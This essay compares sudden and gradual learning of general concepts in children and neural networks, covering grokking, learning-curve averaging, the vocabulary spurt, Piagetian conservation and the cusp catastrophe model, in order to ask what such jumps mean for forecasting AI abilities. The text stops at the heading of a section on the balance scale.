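# Sudden and gradual learning of general concepts in children and neural networks, and what it means for forecasting AI

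## What it means to learn a concept suddenly

Learning a general concept means becoming able to answer correctly about new cases. Developmental psychologists have long described some of these gains in children as sudden moves from one stage of thinking to the next. Machine-learning researchers have reported something similar in artificial neural networks, which can fail a class of problems for much of their training and later solve nearly all of them. People who forecast what AI systems will be able to do have reason to ask whether such changes really are sudden and whether there are any warning signs.

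The best-known case in children comes from a conservation task that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. A child sees equal amounts of liquid in two similar glasses. An adult pours the liquid from one glass into a glass of a different shape and asks whether the amounts are still equal. Young children are certain that the glass with the taller column holds more. A year or two later, according to a Macmillan textbook, they are "equally unshakable" in the belief that the amounts are the same. Psychologists often cite this task as evidence that development is discontinuous.

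Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a machine counterpart in *Grokking*. They trained a small neural network on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12 on a clock. The network was given the answers to half of the 9,312 possible divisions, and it got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 training steps. It had very little success on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and came close to a perfect score only near 1,000,000.

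*Learning concepts is dirty work*, an online essay by a teacher, compares children with neural networks and observes that both generalise after a delay. The teacher is rightly unsure what the resemblance means, since learning curves with the same shape can have different causes. What can we infer about the learner from a flat stretch followed by a rise, and could an observer have predicted the rise during the flat stretch?

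### How a network learns, and how a test can show it

A general concept applies beyond the examples from which it was learned. A child who has watched the same adult pour between the same glasses many times might have learned only to say "the same" to that adult with those glasses. A child who understands that pouring leaves an amount unchanged should also apply the idea to a bowl or a row of cups, and should not say "the same" when the adult has openly added more to one glass.

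The same distinction applies to the network. Given 4,656 divisions and their answers, it could store every pair separately, as a phone book does, and still be unable to answer a single new one. Power and colleagues saw exactly this with a harder formula, x³ + xy² + y, again wrapping round at 97. Their networks memorised the examples and never generalised within the training time allowed, even when the examples made up 95% of all the possible cases. Correct performance on problems the learner has not met before is what researchers mean by generalisation, and only problems kept out of training can reveal it. Researchers therefore divide their material into training data, from which the network learns, and test data, which they use only for checking. (Papers often call the second set validation data.)

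A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Power and colleagues' network had about 400,000 of them, and today's large language models have vastly more. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the network produces answers for a batch of examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss, which is high when the answers are badly wrong. The computer then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Practical training methods refine this rule but keep its basic principle. The rule doesn't use the test data, so any improvement on that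 data is a by-product.

Power and colleagues used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or, in this case, single symbols) and processes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, for every token, a mechanism called attention calculates a weight for each earlier token and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

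A network's weights start at random values, its training examples arrive in random order, and in these experiments the training equations were also chosen at random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Power and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with three seeds. Psychologists cannot repeat a childhood to make the same comparison. They also cannot save copies of a child at every age to examine later, as researchers routinely do with networks.

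### Three questions about a jump

A jump is a change in measured performance that is brief compared with the flat periods before and after it. The word describes only the shape of the performance curve, whatever the cause. It takes separate evidence to show whether the measured behaviour changed suddenly, whether whatever produces the behaviour changed suddenly, and whether anyone could have predicted the change.

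Whether a change in behaviour looks sudden depends on how performance is scored and how time is plotted. A scoring rule that gives no credit for partial success can make steady improvement look abrupt, and so can a logarithmic time axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. In Power and colleagues' division experiment, the network fits its training examples by about 1,000 steps, starts to improve on new problems at about 100,000, and solves them reliably by about 1,000,000. On a logarithmic axis, the test score rises late and steeply. On an ordinary axis, the rise could take up as much as nine-tenths of the run. The gap between fitting the examples and solving new problems is very large on either axis, but the rise looks sudden largely because the axis is logarithmic.

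Whether the underlying change was sudden is harder to establish, since a learner can know more than it shows. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) describe training mice to lick for water after one tone and hold back after another. They also included some trials in which no water was available. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better in those trials than in the rewarded ones. The researchers concluded that the mice had learned the rule quickly and in similar ways, while their performance in rewarded trials caught up slowly and unevenly, perhaps because thirsty animals lick too readily. The rewarded trials alone would have made the learning look later and more gradual than it was. Behaviour can also change suddenly when the underlying change is gradual, if a quantity inside the learner grows smoothly but affects behaviour only once it passes a threshold.

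Whether a change is predictable is also a separate question from whether it is sudden. Astronomers can date abrupt events such as solar eclipses centuries ahead, while few people forecast share prices well, although these mostly drift. Someone forecasting learning would like to know whether a jump will come at all, when, and how high performance will then go, and may predict one of these correctly without predicting the others. It helps to find a precursor, an internal or behavioural change that comes before the jump and could be used to predict it. Many things change in a learner before any given jump, however, so a researcher who already knows the outcome will nearly always find one that seems to predict it. A precursor is convincing if someone specified it beforehand and it is absent when no jump follows.

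### Four axes on which a jump can lie

"Sudden" also needs a horizontal axis, and reports about children and about AI use four different ones.

| Axis | What is being compared | What else varies along it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | One child at different ages, or different children of different ages | Schooling, language, memory and brain growth |
| Training step | One network at successive points in its training | Little, if the training procedure stays fixed |
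| Model size | Separate networks, usually each at the end of its training | Often the amount of data and computation |
| Calendar time | The models available at successive dates | Size, data, training methods, and what people choose to test |

A jump in ability with model size is a difference between networks, not a change within one learner. Suppose a skill appears after 100,000 training steps in a small network and after 20,000 in a large one, and a company trains both for 50,000. The small network fails and the large one passes, so the skill seems to depend on size, although the small network would have acquired it with longer training. If the company releases the large network a year after the small one, the public also sees a jump over time. Neither jump depends on how steeply the skill rose during training, because the results would be the same if the large network had learned it gradually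 but finished before step 50,000.

### How averages hide jumps

Much of what psychologists know about learning comes from group averages, which can make sudden learning look gradual. If 100 learners each jump instantly from a score of 0 to a score of 1, at times spread evenly over weeks 10 to 30, then five jump each week and the group mean rises steadily by 5 percentage points a week. At week 20 the mean is 50%, a score that no learner has. The slope of the mean is the share of learners who jump per week, so it shows how their timing varies but not how fast any of them learned.

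The remedy is to look at individuals, or to shift each curve before averaging so that week 0 is the moment that learner changed. Shifting the curves of the 100 imaginary learners restores the step to its full height. Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend aligning animals' curves this way. When scores are noisy, however, aligning the curves makes the average a little too steep, because the moment a learner first crosses a criterion tends to fall in a lucky streak.

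In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that group curves misrepresent how individual animals learn. They went back to individual records from several standard experiments on conditioning and maze learning, with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. The smooth group curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, was largely a product of averaging. Individual animals typically stayed at their untrained level and then rose abruptly, often almost in a single step, to about the level of a well-trained animal. The researchers proposed that the animal accumulates evidence and at some point decides to act on it. On that view, the group curve cannot measure how fast animals learn, and the better measure is how long each one takes to start responding.

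Later work narrowed that conclusion. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion and fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats learning to approach a food tray. Responding often began late, as they had reported, but then increased relatively gradually. Harris also found that a much older idea fitted each rat's record just as well. In this account, associative strength grows smoothly from the first trial, but the rat does not respond until the strength reaches a threshold. For example, if strength covers 2% of its remaining distance to the maximum on every trial, and responding starts at half the maximum, the rat will not respond for about 35 trials, even though it is learning fastest during those trials. So a long flat period followed by a rise, even in a single animal, is compatible with associative strength that grows smoothly throughout.

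Research on human memory shows a similar pattern in individuals. In a method that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, people recall one list after another without being told that one list keeps returning. Their average recall of that list improves a little with each repetition, and for decades researchers took this to mean that every repetition strengthens the memory slightly. *Revisiting Hebb* (Musfeld and Oberauer, 2026) analysed two experiments of about 300 people each, an earlier one with arrays of coloured squares and a new one with strings of nine consonants. Its statistical model estimated when each person started to improve and how fast they then improved, and it allowed for people who never did. In both experiments, the average rose smoothly even though it included individuals who gained nothing at first and then improved much faster than the average suggested.

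Musfeld and Oberauer also asked participants after every trial whether they had seen that list before. Everyone who both learned the list and noticed the repetition noticed it before they improved or at the same time. Noticing is therefore a possible precursor, but it is of limited use to a forecaster when it coincides with the improvement. Memorising one list is also much less than acquiring a concept. Experiments in which people sort objects by an unstated rule are closer to that, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* raises the same objection there, that people may discover the rule suddenly but at different times, so the average mixes those who have found it with those who have not.

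An individual's learning curve can also be generally smooth with several modest transitions, rather than one big step. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 people's records on four cognitive tasks, each record with 500 measurements. Psychologists had long described improvement with practice as a single smooth curve of diminishing gains. Several such curves joined end to end fitted individuals' records better, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance usually dipped briefly at a join and then rose above its earlier level. Neither "sudden" nor "gradual" adequately describes this whole course of learning.

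### How gaps between tests create jumps

Infrequent testing can produce the opposite error. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) asked the parents of 11 infants to note every day which of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing, their child had shown. This gave 261 usable records, each following one skill in one child. In only 15.7% of them did the skill appear in a single transition. In the others it switched between present and absent about 13 times on average. When the researchers deleted days from the records to imitate monthly observations, 92.7% of the same records looked like a single step.

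Infrequent observation distorts yes-or-no measures and measures of quantity in opposite ways. If a child gains and loses a skill several times between visits, a yes-or-no record can show a single jump. If a quantity grows in bursts, widely spaced measurements make the growth look smooth. Adolph and colleagues cite studies in which infants measured daily grew by as much as 1.65 centimetres in a day, with days or weeks of no growth between bursts. Measurements taken every few months produce the smooth curves on a paediatrician's chart. Crawling and height are not concepts, and the families were few and mostly academic, but the same sampling problem applies to any learner. A developmental study that tests each child once a year, or a comparison of three sizes of language model, cannot establish how abrupt a change was between one observation and the next.

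### The vocabulary spurt

Psychologists described a jump in early word learning that most children appear not to make. In the traditional account, toddlers add a few words a month until they know about 50, usually towards the end of the second year, and then start learning much faster. Several theories attributed this change to a mental breakthrough. The most influential was the "naming insight", the realisation that words refer to things or that everything has a name.

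Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, objected that earlier studies had not tested for a switch in the rate of learning. Studies commonly counted a child as having had a spurt once the child learned 10 new words within two and a half weeks. Goldfield and Reznick (1990) used that criterion and found a spurt in 13 of 18 children. But every child who reaches a normal adult vocabulary must cross such a threshold eventually, even if the rate of learning rises gradually, and the words learned on one trip to the zoo might be enough to cross it.

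Ganger and Brent compared two curves for each child, both showing new words per day against the number of words already known. One was a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from a low rate to a higher one and stays there. Its formula is *a* / (1 + e^(−b(x − c))), where *x* is current vocabulary, *a* the later rate, *b* the steepness of the change and *c* the vocabulary at which it happens. The other was a quadratic curve, which can bend upwards but has no point of transition. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, so neither has the advantage of extra flexibility. They counted a spurt only if the transition fell between 20 and 90 words and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic.

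Four of the 20 children in their new sample passed. So did one of 17 children whose records they recovered from Goldfield and Reznick's published graphs, which suggests that the earlier, much higher count was due mainly to the method. One more child, from a detailed diary study, did not pass. In total, 5 of 38 children passed, or 7 if two borderline cases are included. Addressing the remaining objections changed the results little. Counting only nouns gave one or two spurts among 11 children, and following 18 children until their vocabularies reached 150 words revealed no spurts after 91 words.

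This is good evidence that not every child has a spurt, but weaker evidence that the other children learned smoothly. In eight of the 17 reanalysed records, both curves accounted for more than 93% of the variation, so the two were hard to tell apart, and a child with a modest switch would have failed the 100-to-1 test. Still, theories that depend on a breakthrough in every child require evidence of it in more than a fifth of children.

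*Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that two ordinary conditions are enough to make word learning speed up: children work on many words at once, and few words are easy while many are harder. In the simulation, each of 10,000 words gained one point per time step, and the learner knew a word when its points reached that word's own threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve with its peak at 4,000 steps. If the curve's standard deviation is 1,000 steps, the learner learns about 230 words in the first 2,000 steps and about 4,770 in the next 2,000, even though evidence about each word accumulates at a constant pace.

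The mathematics is the same as for the 100 learners, with words in place of people. Each word goes from unknown to known in one step, so the total grows at the rate at which words cross their thresholds. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the total grows steadily. If there are more words at each higher level of difficulty, growth speeds up, and it slows again when there are fewer words at the hardest levels. McMurray found the same acceleration after replacing the bell curve with difficulties estimated from how often the 2,000 most frequent English words occur in speech.

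A simulation of this kind proves that vocabulary growth can accelerate without a special mechanism, but not that children lack one. McMurray also ran versions in which each learned word made the remaining words easier to learn, as a naming insight might, and versions in which each learned word made them harder. Vocabulary growth accelerated in both, so we can't tell from the acceleration which version, if either, resembles how children learn.

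## Children learning that liquid keeps its amount

A child's vocabulary can grow faster simply because the child learns many separate words at around the same time. Conservation is a stricter test of sudden learning because it is a single idea, and children who lack it give confident wrong answers.

### Piaget's task and his explanation

In the pouring task, the adult asks the child to compare the amounts before and after the pouring, and then to explain the second answer. Piaget sorted the answers into three groups. Some children consistently pick the glass with the higher level. Others waver, judging sometimes by height and sometimes by width, and may change their answer when the adult argues for the opposite one. The most advanced say that the amounts are the same, and can explain that nobody added or removed anything, or that the new column of liquid is taller but also narrower.

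Children get worse at this task before they get better. Van der Maas and Molenaar noted in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995) that very young children answer at chance level, four- to six-year-olds score below chance, and older children score above it. Children who judge the amount by the liquid's height are wrong every time, and to improve they have to abandon a rule that seems obviously right.

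Piaget believed that a new structure of thought takes over from an old one at this point. He used "structure" to mean an organised set of mental operations, such as imagining the liquid poured back. The child at first attends only to the liquid's height, then notices its width, and finds that the two suggest different answers. This conflict unsettles the old way of thinking until the child constructs operations that resolve it. The new structure absorbs the old one, and the child also uses it to think about number, classes and order. Piaget called the earlier stage preoperational and the later one concrete-operational, and placed the change at about age seven.

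On this account, each child changes abruptly, and many abilities change together. These two claims need separate evidence, because a child could improve suddenly on the pouring task alone.

### An equation that can jump

Psychologists argued about stages for decades without agreeing on what a transition was. Hartelman and Molenaar, in *Detection of developmental transitions*, observe that researchers often described it only as a "large and rapid change", which is hard to test. Van der Maas and Molenaar had proposed something more exact in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992). They turned to catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies the ways in which smoothly changing conditions can make a system switch from one state to another. Their choice was the cusp model:

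X³ − aX − b = 0

Here the behaviour X is how well the child conserves, and *a* and *b* are the two controlling variables. We can picture X as the position of a ball in a landscape whose height is X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX. The left-hand side of the cusp equation is the slope of that landscape, so the equation holds wherever the ground is flat and the ball can rest. After a small push, the ball returns to its place if it was at the bottom of a valley, but rolls away if it was at the top of a hill.

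Suppose *a* is 3. When *b* is 0, the landscape has valleys at about X = −1.73 and X = 1.73, with a hill between them at X = 0. The ball starts in the left valley. As *b* slowly rises, the landscape tilts to the right, and the left valley moves a little and gets shallower. At *b* = 2 it merges with the hill and disappears at X = −1, so the ball rolls to the only remaining valley, at X = 2. If *b* then falls, the ball stays in the right valley even after *b* drops below 2, because that valley still exists. At *b* = −2 the right valley disappears at X = 1, and the ball rolls to X = −2.

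| *b* | X when *a* = 3 and *b* is rising | X when *a* = 3 and *b* is falling | X when *a* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 1, then −2 | −0.60 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −0.32 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| 2 | −1, then 2 | 2 | 0.60 |

When *a* is 3, the state at any *b* between −2 and 2 depends on the direction from which the system came, an effect called hysteresis. When *a* is −3, there is only one valley at every *b*, so X follows *b* smoothly in both directions. In general, the jumps occur where 27b² = 4a³. With *a* = 3, this becomes 27b² = 108, so *b* is 2 or −2.

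Van der Maas's later textbook, the Santa Fe Institute's *Complex systems research in Psychology*, illustrates the model with a business card. If you push an upright card sideways, it bends smoothly and springs back when you let go. If you also press down on its top edge, it bows to one side and stays there, and it snaps to the other side only when the sideways push is strong enough. The downward force corresponds to *a* and the sideways force to *b*.

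For conservation, van der Maas and Molenaar chose two opposing variables, the child's cognitive capacity and how misleading the glasses look. Roughly, *b* is capacity minus misleadingness and *a* is their sum. A child guesses if both are low, judges by height if capacity is low and the display is strongly misleading, and conserves if capacity is high and the display misleads little. If both are high, either answer is stable and the child can jump from one to the other. The equation does not specify the order in which the two variables change with age, so van der Maas and Molenaar had to assume one. They also expected some children to improve smoothly, on a path that avoids the region where both answers are stable.

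### Eight signs, and which of them are distinctive

Earlier models of conservation could also produce fast improvement. In 1969 Flavell and Wohlwill gave the chance of a correct answer as P_a × P_b^(1−k), where P_a is the probability that the child has the relevant operation, P_b (between 0 and 1) expresses the difficulty of the item, and *k* measures how far the child has overcome that difficulty. For an item with P_b = 0.5, the chance climbs from 0 to 0.5 as P_a goes from 0 to 1, then from 0.5 to 1 as *k* goes from 0 to 1, and the model sets no limit on how fast this happens. But each combination of values gives exactly one chance of success, whether those values are rising or falling, so this model never has two valleys.

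Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore needed observations that would distinguish a cusp from fast continuous change, and they took eight such signs, called catastrophe flags, from the mathematical literature.

| Flag | What an observer would see | Would fast continuous change show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A score goes from low to high with nothing in between | Yes, unless tests are frequent enough to catch the values in between |
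| Bimodality | Many children's scores form two peaks | Yes |
| Inaccessibility | Nobody can remain at an intermediate score | No, though few children would be there at any one time |
| Hysteresis | The switch up and the switch down happen at different points | No |
| Divergence | Children who start almost alike and follow the same path end up in different states | No |
| Anomalous variance | Answers become unusually variable near the change | Yes, if the change is steep |
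| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance causes a large swing | Yes, if the change is steep |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes unusually long | Yes, if the change is steep |

A bimodal distribution can easily arise without a cusp. If each child takes two weeks to change, and children change at times spread evenly over two years, only about 2% of them are partway through the change on any given day.

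The last three rows of the table are weaker evidence for the cusp model than van der Maas and Molenaar thought in 1995. They regarded anomalous variance as unique to the model and thought the two rows below it probably were too. *Cusps and butterflies*, a study of marine ecosystems, points out that unusual behaviour such as critical slowing down also occurs in systems that change smoothly but steeply. The model's equation confirms this. When *b* is 0 and *a* is negative, a small displacement from the resting point dies away at a rate of −*a*. The rate is 3 at *a* = −3 and 0.1 at *a* = −0.1, so recovery takes thirty times as long at the second value, although no jump is possible at either. A small change in *b* also moves X thirty times as far at the second value.

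The remaining signs of a cusp are inaccessibility, hysteresis and divergence. Inaccessibility is hard to distinguish from rarity, and *Cusps and butterflies* warns that noise can remove both hysteresis and divergence. Finding hysteresis would be strong evidence for a cusp, but failing to find it in data as noisy as children's answers at age six is only weak evidence against one.

### Following 101 children

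Van der Maas and Molenaar had to test the same children often to catch a jump as it happened. This made interviews impractical, so they wrote a computer version. The child judges the amounts in two glasses on the screen, sees an arrow that stands for the pouring, and judges again by pressing one of three keys. In some items equal amounts end up at different heights, and in others unequal amounts end up at the same height. A child who judges by height gets both kinds wrong, while one who guesses gets about a third right. A few easy items, where height gives the correct answer, identify the guessers. In a trial with 94 children, the program and a standard interview gave the same result for 79 of them.

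The main study followed 101 children from four classes at one school, aged 6.2 to 10.6 at the start, through 11 sessions in seven months. Of these, 42 judged by height in at least one session and never conserved, and 20 conserved in at least one session and never judged by height. Eight mostly guessed or fitted no group. Van der Maas and Molenaar classed the remaining 31, who did both at different times, as transitional. The scores of 24 of these 31 rose sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. The average score of the other 70 children did not change, so repeated testing alone did not raise scores.

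The researchers then lined up the 24 records at each child's rise and fitted a regression with two terms. One was a steady trend across sessions, and the other was a step that was 0 before the rise and 1 after it. Together the two terms accounted for 88% of the variation. The step mattered a great deal (t = 20.25), but the trend had no reliable effect (t = 1.57). The step also explained more of the variation than a sixth-degree polynomial did, which is a curve that can change direction up to five times.

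This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had selected these 24 children for their sharp rise and aligned the records on it, so a steady trend was unlikely to fit well. Hartelman and Molenaar make a related criticism of catastrophe modelling in general, arguing that a straight line represents continuous change poorly and that a steep S-shaped curve would be a fairer comparison. An S-curve that completes its rise in under three weeks would fit these records about as well as a step does.

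Van der Maas and Molenaar conceded that their result did not prove a jump in the cusp model's sense, because a continuous acceleration could explain the data if the sessions were too far apart. Their best evidence against that explanation came from one child, who switched from judging by height to conserving during a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of one test, so any continuous rise would have had to happen within that pause. The child had judged by height in every earlier session and conserved in every later one.

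The items could also have created the two levels of performance, since each is either right or wrong and all depend on the same rule. Van der Maas and Molenaar replied that other tests made of right-or-wrong items of equal difficulty give totals with a single peak. Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from an item with a continuous answer, where the child is asked to fill an empty glass of a different width with as much liquid as the first glass holds. Hartelman and Molenaar analysed 721 answers to one such item from the same study. The answers clustered around the correct level and the height of the liquid in the first glass. With age, the correct cluster grew and the other shrank.

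Hartelman and Molenaar also ran a formal test for a transition. They smoothed the data until the two-state pattern disappeared, recorded how much smoothing that took, and did the same with data simulated from a borderline model that had no transition. The real data needed more smoothing than 87% of the simulated sets. They took this as a strong indication of a transition, but 13% of the simulated sets needed at least as much smoothing, and the usual cutoff is 5%. The analysis also pooled children by age, so fast continuous change at different ages could have produced the two clusters.

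The evidence on unusual answers near the change is mixed. When the program repeated some items at the end of a session, transitional children were less inconsistent than those who guessed or fitted no group. Alternating between strategies did not distinguish the transitional children either. Answering "equal" to every item, even when the amounts differed, did distinguish them. They produced 15 of the 27 cases of this wrong strategy, and seven of these children used it just before they began to conserve. Perhaps they had discovered that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and were applying the discovery too widely, but that is only a guess, since nobody asked them for reasons. The strategy has limited value as a precursor because it made up only 6% of transitional children's response patterns, and 12 of the 27 cases came from children who made no transition during the study.

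### Looking for hysteresis

Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for hysteresis, a delay in switching back to the earlier answer, by making the display more misleading and then less so. An adult rolled a clay ball into a sausage 10 centimetres long, lengthened it to 20, 40 and 80, and then shortened it through the same lengths, asking at each step whether it still weighed the same as another ball. A child near the transition might answer correctly up to 40 centimetres, wrongly at 80, and still wrongly when the sausage returned to 40.

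They gave this test to 65 children. Forty-three were right at every length, and four gave the same wrong answer throughout. Among the rest, they counted 11 sequences, some from the same child, with one or two clean switches. Only two of the 11 showed hysteresis, the delay that the cusp model predicts. Five showed the reverse, with the second switch coming too early, one switched at the same point in both directions, and three switched only once. A version with liquid on the computer, given to 80 children, produced four hysteresis patterns and two single switches.

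Van der Maas and Molenaar called the results inconclusive and suggested using finer steps and more transitional children. As van der Maas explains in his textbook, random variation can also make switches come early and erase the delay. But the two sequences that fit are too few to support a cusp, especially when five others run the wrong way. Researchers later looked for the same flags on a balance-scale task. In the introduction to his chapter for the Santa Fe Institute, van der Maas recalls that his job was to clarify what a transition was and to prove Piaget's hypothesis. He thinks he did the first, but calls it "debatable" whether he proved the stage theory.

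### Whether a stage explains anything

Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, argued that Piaget's stages describe behaviour without explaining it. Suppose a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the oral stage. If the only evidence for that stage is behaviour like this, the answer only redescribes the thumb-sucking. For a stage to explain behaviour, researchers must be able to measure the stage's cause separately from the behaviour, and Piaget gave them no way to do this.

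Piaget had relied heavily on abilities appearing in the same order everywhere. Brainerd replied that many such sequences follow from the definitions of the abilities. For example, children everywhere learn to add before they multiply because multiplying whole numbers is repeated adding, so explaining the order doesn't require a theory of stages. Brainerd thought only one of Piaget's five criteria for stages could persuade a careful investigator, namely that new abilities should arrive in spurts separated by quieter periods. But as Brainerd read the data, concrete-operational skills emerged smoothly throughout the school years.

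The later work answers part of this. Most of the flags require only observations of behaviour, so researchers can test for a transition before they know its cause. The 24 sharp rises are the kind of spurt Brainerd said was missing, at least on one task. His evidence for smoothness was largely that different skills appear at different ages, but each skill could still develop quickly.

The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss. Van der Maas and Molenaar did not measure cognitive capacity in their sample, and they acknowledged that they had no evidence that it is a controlling variable. Until someone measures it, saying that a child has entered the region with two valleys adds little to saying that the child's answers are about to change or have just changed.

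In the worked example of the cusp model, X jumps even though *b* rises at a constant pace. Brainerd's further assumption that a spurt in behaviour would indicate a spurt in its cause, such as a hormonal change or starting school, is therefore unsafe. Anyone who watches for an equally sudden cause to predict the jump could miss it.

Brainerd's own theory was that children draw their answers from a set of rules. Molenaar (1986), in *Issues with a rule-sampling theory of conservation learning*, objected that the theory did not explain where the rules come from or how a child generalises by recognising that a rule applies to a new task.

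### What the child thinks the adult is asking

A child may fail the task because of how the adult asks. Someone who repeats a question after hearing the answer often wants a different answer, and an adult who pointedly rearranges things seems to think the rearrangement matters. In 1974 the psychologists James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested this by having a toy bear, "naughty teddy", disturb a row of counters as if by accident. Four-year-olds did much better than when the adult moved the counters on purpose. In a version described by JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, 62% of answers were correct after the apparent accident and 12% after the deliberate change.

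Samuel and Bryant tested the effect of repeating the question by leaving out the one before the transformation. According to a summary from the educational film-maker ShortCutsTV (2017), children did better with one question than with the usual two. Older children still did better than younger ones in every version.

These experiments show that the age at which a child passes depends partly on the test. They do not explain why a child would change abruptly on a test that stays the same, unless the child's understanding of the question changes. The Amsterdam program removed the adult who pours but kept both questions. Still, a child who only changed the answer because of the second question would have no reason to prefer the taller column to the wider one. In 417 sets of answers, children called unequal amounts equal and chose the taller column in the other items, while in 20 sets they made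 the same error but chose the wider column. Most of these children were probably judging by height, even if the second question encouraged some of them to do so.

### Old and new strategies side by side

The American psychologist Robert Siegler doubted that one way of thinking replaces another at all. Siegler and Crowley's *The Microgenetic Method* describes how to test this by observing individual children throughout the period of change, frequently relative to the speed of the change, and analysing their behaviour trial by trial. Van der Maas and Molenaar considered their own computerised study related to this method, although they did not ask children to explain their answers.

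Siegler's studies, including one of number conservation, typically found gradual change. A child would use several strategies in the same period, sometimes solving one problem with a better strategy and the next with a worse one. A new strategy could appear quite suddenly and still take many sessions to become the usual one. On this view, a child's first correct answer is weak evidence of when the child will become reliable, so a forecaster would have to predict the two dates separately.

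The pattern varies between concepts. *What leads children to adopt new strategies* (2006) followed five-year-olds learning class inclusion, the idea that a group cannot be larger than a group that contains it. For example, there cannot be more dogs than animals. Once the children discovered how to solve the problems, they seldom went back to their old errors. They also learned more from logical explanations of the correct answer than from empirical ones.

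The cusp model is compatible with overlapping strategies, because it allows children to switch back and forth while both answers are stable. If the model is right, a child's answers within a session should be mostly consistent, whereas if strategies compete on every problem, they should often be mixed. In the 101-child study, about 80% of the sets of answers fitted either the height rule or conservation best, and only 43 of more than 800 were tied between patterns. That favours consistency, but with six standard items per session, the scoring could overlook a stray answer that Siegler's method would have recorded, along with the child's reason.

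### Years between one conservation and the next

The evidence supports Piaget's claim about breadth less well than his claim about timing. Children pass different conservation tasks years apart, but if one general structure made conservation possible, a child who acquired it should soon pass them all. Children usually conserve number at about six or seven. They accept at about seven that a squashed ball of clay still contains the same amount of clay, but only at nine or ten that it weighs the same, and at eleven or twelve that it takes up the same volume. So a seven-year-old can insist that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage keeps the amount of clay the same but makes it lighter.

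Piaget knew about these delays and called them horizontal décalage, French for a shift or lag. The name does not explain them, and a theory that allows gaps of several years between tasks with the same logic makes no useful prediction about when children will master the next task. Brainerd adds that other concrete-operational skills are just as scattered. Children can put objects in order of size before the stage is supposed to begin, and some do not master class inclusion until the stage should be over. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) reviewed Piagetian research and asked whether general structures exist and whether the abilities that should depend on them appear together.

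Part of the lag may come from extra demands in some of the tests. Brainerd points out that a test of weight uses the same balls of clay as a test of amount but also requires the child to understand a balance. These extra demands still don't support the prediction that one change should bring about the others.

Averaging across these tasks would hide a quick change on each one, just as averaging across learners does. An observer who saw a child jump on the liquid task at seven and concluded that the child understood conservation in general would be wrong about weight for another two or three years. The cusp model can describe each task separately, so it does not depend on Piaget's general structure. But in that case, a jump on one task is little evidence about the child's thinking as a whole.

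### Gestures as a sign of readiness

Some children who fail conservation tasks are closer to passing than others. Schonfeld (1990), in *The Child's Understanding of Correspondence Relations*, gave four- to seven-year-olds comparison problems about pairing objects between sets, combining larger and smaller amounts, and the relation between a row's length and its density. Children who failed number conservation still did better than chance on some of these problems, and performance on the two kinds of task was related. Children evidently have some of the relevant knowledge before they give the correct answer, which fits gradual learning better than sudden acquisition of the whole concept.

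Another sign is a mismatch between children's gestures and their explanations, which Breckinridge Church, Michelle Perry and Susan Goldin-Meadow noticed in some children in the 1980s. A child might say that one glass has more because it is taller while using two hands to show how wide the other one is. The child has noticed both dimensions but mentions only one. When the researchers taught conservation, children who often showed such mismatches gained more from the lesson than children whose words and gestures agreed. *Learning in Waves* (Bower, 2001) reports that Martha Alibali and her colleagues also tracked mismatches in schoolchildren solving mathematics problems with equations, where gestures sometimes revealed a strategy that the children had not yet put into words.

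Van der Maas and Molenaar suggested treating gesture mismatch as a case of anomalous variance. It fits that description, but as the equation showed, variability near a change does not establish a cusp. Mismatch is useful whether or not the cusp model is right, because it can be observed while the child's spoken answer is still wrong, and it distinguishes children whom a test score would group together. However, predicting who will benefit from teaching, as mismatch does, is different from predicting the week in which an untaught child will change.

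### The counting principle

A similar dispute concerns how children learn what counting is for. Many two- and three-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but hand over a random handful when an adult asks for four toys. In the early 1990s Karen Wynn found that children learn the exact meanings of "one", "two" and "three" in that order, months apart. They then seem to realize quite suddenly that counting works for larger numbers too. Susan Carey explains this as an inductive leap in which the child notices that each next word in the list means one more object. If she is right, the child learns a rule that covers every number in the list in a single step.

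Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner (2012) tested whether children who had passed Wynn's task knew that rule. They told children how many objects a box held, added one, and asked which of two numbers it held now. Many who could count out any number on request did poorly, even with fairly small numbers, and the children who did well tended to be more experienced counters. Passing Wynn's task therefore seems to show that a child has learned a reliable procedure. Children come to understand why the procedure works later and more gradually, so a researcher who used only Wynn's task would mistake learning the procedure for understanding it.

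## The balance scale in children and in small networks

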